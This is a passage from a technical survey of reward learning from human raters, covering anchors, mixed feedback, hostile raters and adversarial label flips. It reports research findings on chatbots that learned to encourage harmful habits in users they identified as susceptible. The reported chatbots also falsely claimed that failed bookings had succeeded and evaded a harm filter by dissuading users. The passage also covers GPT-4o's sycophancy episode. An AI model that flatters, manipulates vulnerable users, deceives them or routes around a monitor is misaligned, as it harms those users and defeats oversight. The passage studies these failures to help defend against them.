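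One verified answer from the hidden subset would show which of the two worlds is real. A tool that flagged the subset would let developers find a prompt from it immediately. Without the tool, if the subset made up 5% of all prompts, they would need to verify 59 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including one from it.

### Anchors

An *anchor* is a check on quality from outside the panel, such as a verified answer. Developers often send outputs for an extra check when raters disagree, but shared errors occur where raters agree. On Kohli's main set, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Checking 50 of them at random would therefore have a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

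A few anchors can also stabilise training. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run, but showed the judge the true answer on a small share of prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10%, and fell only slightly when it was 1%.

They suggest that the known answers keep the judge's idea of correctness from changing. Another possible reason is that a logarithmic reward penalizes confident rejections heavily. Suppose a trick raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99% on most prompts, which adds 0.04 to the reward. If the judge sees the true answer on 1% of prompts and the probability there falls from 95% to 0.1%, the trick lowers the reward by 6.9 on each of those prompts, or by 0.07 on average over all prompts, which is more than the gain. This might not work for questions whose answers nobody can verify, because a policy could learn to use its tricks only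 on those questions.

When no verified answer exists, developers may use a stronger model or an expert as the anchor. If the anchor makes errors too, the panel looks worse than it is. Suppose the anchor reports $q+\eta$, where $q$ is the output's true quality and $\eta$ is an independent error with variance $\tau^2$. A developer who subtracts this from the panel's average score obtains $\bar e-\eta$, which has variance

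$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)+\tau^2.$$

Every rater's estimated error includes $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the anchor's error, so the anchor's mistakes look like an error that all the raters share. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another reward model, so some of the apparent correlation may have come from that model's errors.

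A second anchor can remove this effect. Suppose the two anchors have errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ that are independent of each other and of the panel's errors. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e-\eta_1,\ \bar e-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e),$$

because all the other terms are zero. In a simulation where the panel's true error variance was 0.625 and each anchor's was 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

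The correction can fail badly if the anchors share the panel's errors. In the example of nine raters with a shared error variance of 0.45, if both anchors also contained exactly this shared error, the error that the developers were trying to measure would cancel out of both differences. The estimate would be 0.06 instead of the true 0.51, and the panel would look even better than nine independent raters.

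Anchors therefore need to work differently from the panel and from each other. An exact check of the answer and a separate AI judge are a better pair than two similar AI judges. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model measured quality poorly there.

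Formal guarantees require far more anchors than simple checks do. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the panel's error variance that holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, compared with a typical estimated variance of 0.017, so the limit was valid but too loose to be useful. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

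### Mixing kinds of feedback

Another way to make errors less alike is to collect different kinds of feedback. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, learn one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, where a stop means that a supervisor interrupts the system. The method has a separate formula for how each kind of feedback depends on the reward:

- Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model.
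- Experts giving demonstrations usually choose actions with a higher long-term reward.
- A rating depends on which of several thresholds the total reward has passed.
- Supervisors become more likely to stop the system as its mistakes add up.

Training fits a reward function that makes all the feedback probable. Developers don't have to choose how much weight each kind of feedback gets, although the formulas contain assumptions about how reliable each kind is.

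The kinds of feedback complemented one another in simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations showed which actions were good along an expert's route but revealed little about other places. Ratings helped by identifying the goal, and stops by identifying places to avoid.

Baur and colleagues then made each kind of feedback less reliable than the model assumed. When the model learned from a single, corrupted kind, it kept 10% to 79% of its normal performance in two grid worlds. When it learned from all four kinds, it kept at least 90% if the corrupted kind was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% if it was demonstrations, about the same as when all four were corrupted. Mixing feedback therefore helped unless demonstrations, the most influential kind, were unreliable.

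The model with four kinds of feedback also had more feedback in total. In a separate test without corruption, Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total amount. Mixtures matched or beat the best single kind in simulated control tasks, but in the grid worlds it was often better to use only one informative kind.

All the feedback was simulated, and the corruptions mostly made it noisier or changed how readily the supervisor intervened. None of them made different kinds of feedback reflect the same mistaken goal. A person who wrongly believes that a robot should always take the shortest route will demonstrate that route, rate it highly and stop the robot when it strays from the route. All three kinds of feedback would then support the same mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it to the model.

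## Raters who change and models that adapt to them

Most methods for combining raters assume that each rater keeps answering in the same way, but labels can change during collection for four reasons. People with different tastes may join the panel. Existing raters may change their standards. A hostile rater may answer honestly until developers trust them, then start to lie. Finally, the policy may learn to influence its raters, or to recognise them and give each one whatever they will approve of.

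### New raters and new standards

Suppose half of a panel chooses the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and the other half chooses it 30% of the time, so the panel chooses it 55% of the time overall. Six months later, the overall figure is 40%. Recruitment may have changed the split between the groups from 50:50 to 20:80 while everyone kept the same tastes. Or the split may be the same, and both groups may now choose the shorter answer 15 percentage points less often. Anonymous labels fit both explanations. If developers know who gave each label, they can check whether the long-standing raters have changed their answers.

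If only the mix of raters has changed, developers can give more weight to the group that has shrunk until the panel matches the population they want to serve. If the raters' standards have changed, developers have to decide which standard is right, because raters may have learned to spot a mistake they used to miss, or they may have grown used to the policy's style.

When standards drift steadily, dropping old labels reduces the error from out-of-date opinions but leaves fewer labels to average. Suppose approval of some style falls by one percentage point a month, and raters judge 100 relevant pairs a month. An average over the last month lags current approval by half a point, but its sampling error is 5 points. An average over the last year has a sampling error of 1.4 points but lags by 6. Four months is close to the best compromise, with a lag of 2 points and a sampling error of 2.5.

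### A trusted rater who turns

A trust parameter fitted to a rater's whole history reacts slowly when that rater changes, because the old honest labels still count. Developers can instead keep a running score and update it after each label they are able to check:

$$T \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,T + \eta\,c,$$

where $T$ is the rater's trust and $c$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The score moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards 1 or 0 each time, so a larger $\eta$ forgets the past faster.

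If a rater with a trust of 1 starts to lie on every pair, trust after $n$ labels is $(1-\eta)^n$. But a score that reacts quickly to lies also reacts quickly to honest mistakes. For a rater who is right with probability $p$, each update shrinks the existing variance of the score by a factor of $(1-\eta)^2$ and adds $\eta^2p(1-p)$. The two effects balance at a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}}.$$

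| $\eta$ | Lies until trust falls below one half | Total weight of all the lies | Standard deviation for an honest rater who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 20 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 0.13 |

If each label counts in proportion to the rater's trust just before it, the lies add up to at most $1/\eta$ fully trusted labels, however long the rater keeps lying.

Suppose developers dismiss any rater whose trust falls below one half. With $\eta=0.2$, three mistakes in a row are usually enough, and a rater who is right 80% of the time will make three in a row after 155 labels on average. With $\eta=0.05$, the same rater would need ten mistakes in a row to fall from 0.8 to below one half, so they are very unlikely to be dismissed through bad luck.

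A careful saboteur can avoid dismissal at either setting. With $\eta=0.2$, a rater who lies on every fifth label has an average trust of 0.8, the same as the honest rater, and a trust of 0.88 when each lie is told. As with Hao and Duan's weights, the rater can earn trust by labeling unimportant pairs honestly, then lie on the important ones.

These figures count only checked labels. If developers can check one label in ten, a rater who becomes unreliable will give about 140 labels before trust falls below one half at $\eta=0.05$, and about 40 at $\eta=0.2$. If the check is a comparison with other raters on shared items, the score measures agreement with them, which may differ from accuracy.

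### An adversary with a limited number of flips

Developers can also limit the damage without trying to find out who is lying. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that repeatedly shows two outputs and finds out only which one won, a problem known as duelling bandits. Each of $T$ rounds works as follows:

1. A prompt arrives, and the learner chooses two outputs for it.
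2. An honest comparison produces a label, with a probability that depends on the difference in reward.
3. The adversary sees both outputs and the honest label, and decides whether to flip the label. The adversary can do this at most $C$ times in total.
4. The learner sees the resulting label, but not whether it is honest.

The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses by showing these outputs instead of the best one for each prompt. The reward is linear in $d$ known features.

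A flipped label does most harm when it concerns a difference between outputs that earlier comparisons reveal little about, because few other labels contradict it. The algorithm therefore gives each comparison a weight of

$$w=\min\{1,\ c/u\},$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the learner still is about the difference between the two outputs, and $c$ is a cap. If the cap is 0.2, a comparison with an uncertainty of 1 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with an uncertainty of 0.2 or less gets full weight. No label can then shift the estimate by more than $c$, on a scale that takes account of uncertainty, so all the flips together can shift it by at most $cC$. Di and colleagues make $c$ proportional to $1/C$, which keeps this total about as small as the ordinary statistical error.

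R3M limits a label's influence according to how unlikely the label is. Here, by contrast, the weight depends only on the pair, so a rater can't change it by choosing a different label. The rater's record doesn't affect the weight either, so a saboteur who answers honestly for a year before lying gets no more weight than one who lies from the first day.

With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

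$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into probabilities. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case over such functions.

Regret from corruption grows in proportion to the number of flipped labels, while regret from ordinary learning grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, 100 flips add about as much regret as ordinary learning, so the learner can tolerate 1% of labels being wrong without a large increase in regret. Over a million rounds, the two are about equal at 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of labels. If the adversary flips a fixed share of labels, the bound on average regret per round does not approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

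A small slope $\kappa$ can make the bound very large. For the logistic function, the slope is 0.25 at a reward gap of zero and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so allowing gaps of that size multiplies the bound by about 100. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes $\kappa$ from the main term, which applies even without flips, but not from the term that the flips add. The adversary can see which pair the learner has chosen and can save its flips for pairs where one output is clearly better.

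To set the cap, developers must know $C$ or guess an upper limit for it. If the guess is too high, the bound grows as if the adversary had made that many flips. If the guess is too low, average regret may never shrink. Di and colleagues cite a proof that this trade-off is unavoidable against an adversary who sees the learner's choices. An algorithm that learns at close to the best possible rate from honest labels can't also guarantee that average regret will vanish once the number of flips is well above $\sqrt T$.

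The budget covers raters who turn hostile, but not honest raters who change their minds. If a new panel would answer 5% of pairs differently, those differences count as flips, and the budget must grow with the length of training.

Corruption costs more when developers care about rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, train a policy to maximise its average result in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. The learner gets one comparison per attempt, so it can't check a label by asking again. For $K$ attempts, the two main terms of the bound become

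$$\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}.$$

If developers look only at the worst fifth of cases, the ordinary term grows by a factor of 2.2 and the corruption term by a factor of 5. A false label on one of those cases can count up to five times as much as it would in an average over all cases.

They tested the method on a small simulated problem with nine possible policies and four kinds of attack. With 20 flips in 6,000 attempts, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but gave every label full weight. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, so in a run of limited length the protection can increase regret more than the attack does. But the version that ignored corruption was overconfident. The method's confidence set is supposed to contain the true reward throughout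 training. For the two protected versions, it did so in all ten runs. For the unprotected version, it did so in eight of ten runs with 60 flips and in none with 80. Neither this work nor that of Di and colleagues tested language models, whose rewards are unlikely to be linear in features that developers know in advance.

### A policy that learns who is rating

In all these models, the raters' honest answers don't depend on what the policy has learned about them. A chatbot that learns from its own users is different, because the user who rates the reply also wrote the prompt. Afrin and Shihab's bound on best-of-K search doesn't cover a policy and a panel that change together.

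Suppose 2% of users want encouragement for a harmful habit. They rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 4. Other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. A policy that must respond to everyone the same way does best with honest advice, which averages 7.92, compared with 2.14 for encouragement. A policy that can identify the 2% averages 8.02 by encouraging them and giving everyone else honest advice. The gain is small, but the other users' ratings stay the same, so nothing in the reward offsets it.

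Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this behaviour. They used language models to simulate users in four kinds of conversation. The users asked for help with personal problems such as drinking or gambling, asked whether to try something risky, discussed politics, or tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed.

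In each round of training, the chatbot held 160 conversations of each type, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that doesn't need good and bad examples to be paired. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training and rarely misbehaved in these conversations.

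When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then mixed susceptible users with others in the conversations about personal problems. Each user came with a short background note, and the notes for susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

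The note didn't need to mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user:

- When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the first group faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more cautious.
- Without notes, and with opening messages that were hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to target users in a single reply but managed it easily over two.
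- When both groups sent identical opening messages, 75% of conversations with susceptible users became harmful, and so did 20% of conversations with the others.

After training with 2% susceptible users, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language. These tests contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data.

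Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But language models played all the users, and the susceptible users may have rewarded harm more consistently than real people would. The experiments show that a policy can find a small group of susceptible users if one exists and there are cues to identify it, but they don't measure how large that group would be for a real product.

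Later work found that the effect depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of susceptible and other users. They measured targeting as how much more harmful each model became towards the susceptible users. Larger models targeted these users less in the therapy conversations (the rank correlation between size and targeting was −0.84), but more in general advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

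In the therapy setting, the prompt described the model as a therapist and stated that the user was vulnerable. In the other two settings, the model had to infer susceptibility from the user's writing style. Giving the advice chatbot the role of a therapist removed the link between model size and targeting. Also stating the vulnerability and removing the differences in style brought the results close to those for therapy. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle cues.

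Safety training explained much of the protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted users about as much as the smallest chat models did. But the researchers couldn't predict a model's behaviour after training from its initial replies. Their training method compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues instead picked the best ten of 160 conversations, which lets a rare harmful reply enter the training data if a user likes it enough.

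### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

There is also evidence from real users of a deployed product, though it does not show a model targeting particular users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

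OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought that user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not estimate how much each change contributed.

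User approval also led OpenAI to release the model. Users in a small live test seemed to like it, and the company's other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The live test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up, so both would favour flattery if users liked it.

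A mild preference for agreement among raters can make a trained model agree with false claims much more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a policy that maximises a learned reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $r$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting policy. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one by 60:40, a reward gap of 0.41, and the starting policy agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time. The trained policy then agrees 65% of the time at $\beta=5$ and 94% at $\beta=10$.

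Sycophancy also has sources other than approval ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in three families of open models. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Training on preferences added little or nothing. On one test, it reduced sycophancy in two families and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in the third. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence about whether models are already sycophantic before any of this training. These findings suggest that removing user ratings would not remove sycophancy, but they don't contradict OpenAI's account, because the preference data for open models may not resemble thumbs-up ratings from a product's own users.

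### When each conversation has one rater

A median can't help when only the user judges a reply, and pooling ratings across conversations doesn't solve this. If the policy gives a harmful reply only to susceptible users, all the ratings of that reply come from them. The other 98% of users never see the reply, so they can't outvote the susceptible ones.

Developers can make targeting harder by hiding information about the rater from the policy. In the example with 2% susceptible users, encouragement earns a higher expected rating than honest advice only if the user has more than a 55% chance of being susceptible. Starting from 2%, a single cue would have to be about 59 times as common among susceptible users as among others to raise the chance that far. Leaving background notes and memory out of training conversations removes many possible cues. Williams and colleagues point out that paid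 annotators are harder to target because the policy usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply.

This protection is weaker when raters talk to the policy directly, because they reveal things about themselves. In the test with identical opening messages, the chatbot behaved very differently towards the two groups even though it had no background notes. Hiding who the user is also prevents useful adaptation, such as giving a beginner a simpler explanation.

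Hiding the user's goal from the model does not remove the effect of susceptible users on the reward. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the targeting effect and contrasts it with training in which the goal is hidden. It notes that preference learning in theory then optimises an average over the types of user, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. If susceptible users are common enough or give strong enough ratings, a policy that can't single them out may become more indulgent towards everybody.

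### Second ratings and audit items

Developers can ask people other than the user to rate a sample of conversations. With two or more extra ratings, the user no longer controls the median. But a small random sample may include no conversations with susceptible users. If 2% of conversations involve such users, developers need a sample of 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Checking the conversations that training will reward may be more efficient. In the method of Williams and colleagues, these are ten out of every 160.

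Williams and colleagues tried an automated version of this check, in which GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. The filter often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In therapy and politics, it caught most of the obvious cases, yet the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed.

In the booking conversations, the policy adapted to the second rater as well. The filter's input showed that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions described hiding such an error as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter often missed this. A second rater helps only with faults it can recognise, so developers would need to keep looking for new kinds of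 fault as the policy changes.

Developers can use fixed audit items to measure changes in the raters and the policy. For raters, these are pairs with known answers, mixed into ordinary work at regular intervals. If a rater's accuracy on the same items falls, the cause can't be a change in the items. But small sets reveal only large changes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% between two rounds of 50 items, the measured drop has a standard error of about 9 points. With 200 items, it is about 4.5. A hostile rater who recognises the items can answer them honestly and lie elsewhere, so the items have to look like ordinary work, and developers should replace any that raters might remember.

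An audit item for the policy can be one question asked on behalf of two different users. If the difference between the users doesn't justify the change in advice, the policy may be targeting one of them. Choosing the users is difficult, because a tester who compared gullible users with independent ones would probably not think of comparing people who like red with people who like blue. Developers can take user descriptions from real training conversations, which contain the cues that the policy could have learned. Williams and colleagues note that usually only the organisation training the model can do this, because outside testers don't have those conversations.

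OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when live tests look good. Sycophancy tests would probably have helped in April 2025, when the change affected users in general. To find a policy that flatters only a few people, a test has to include the cues that identify them.
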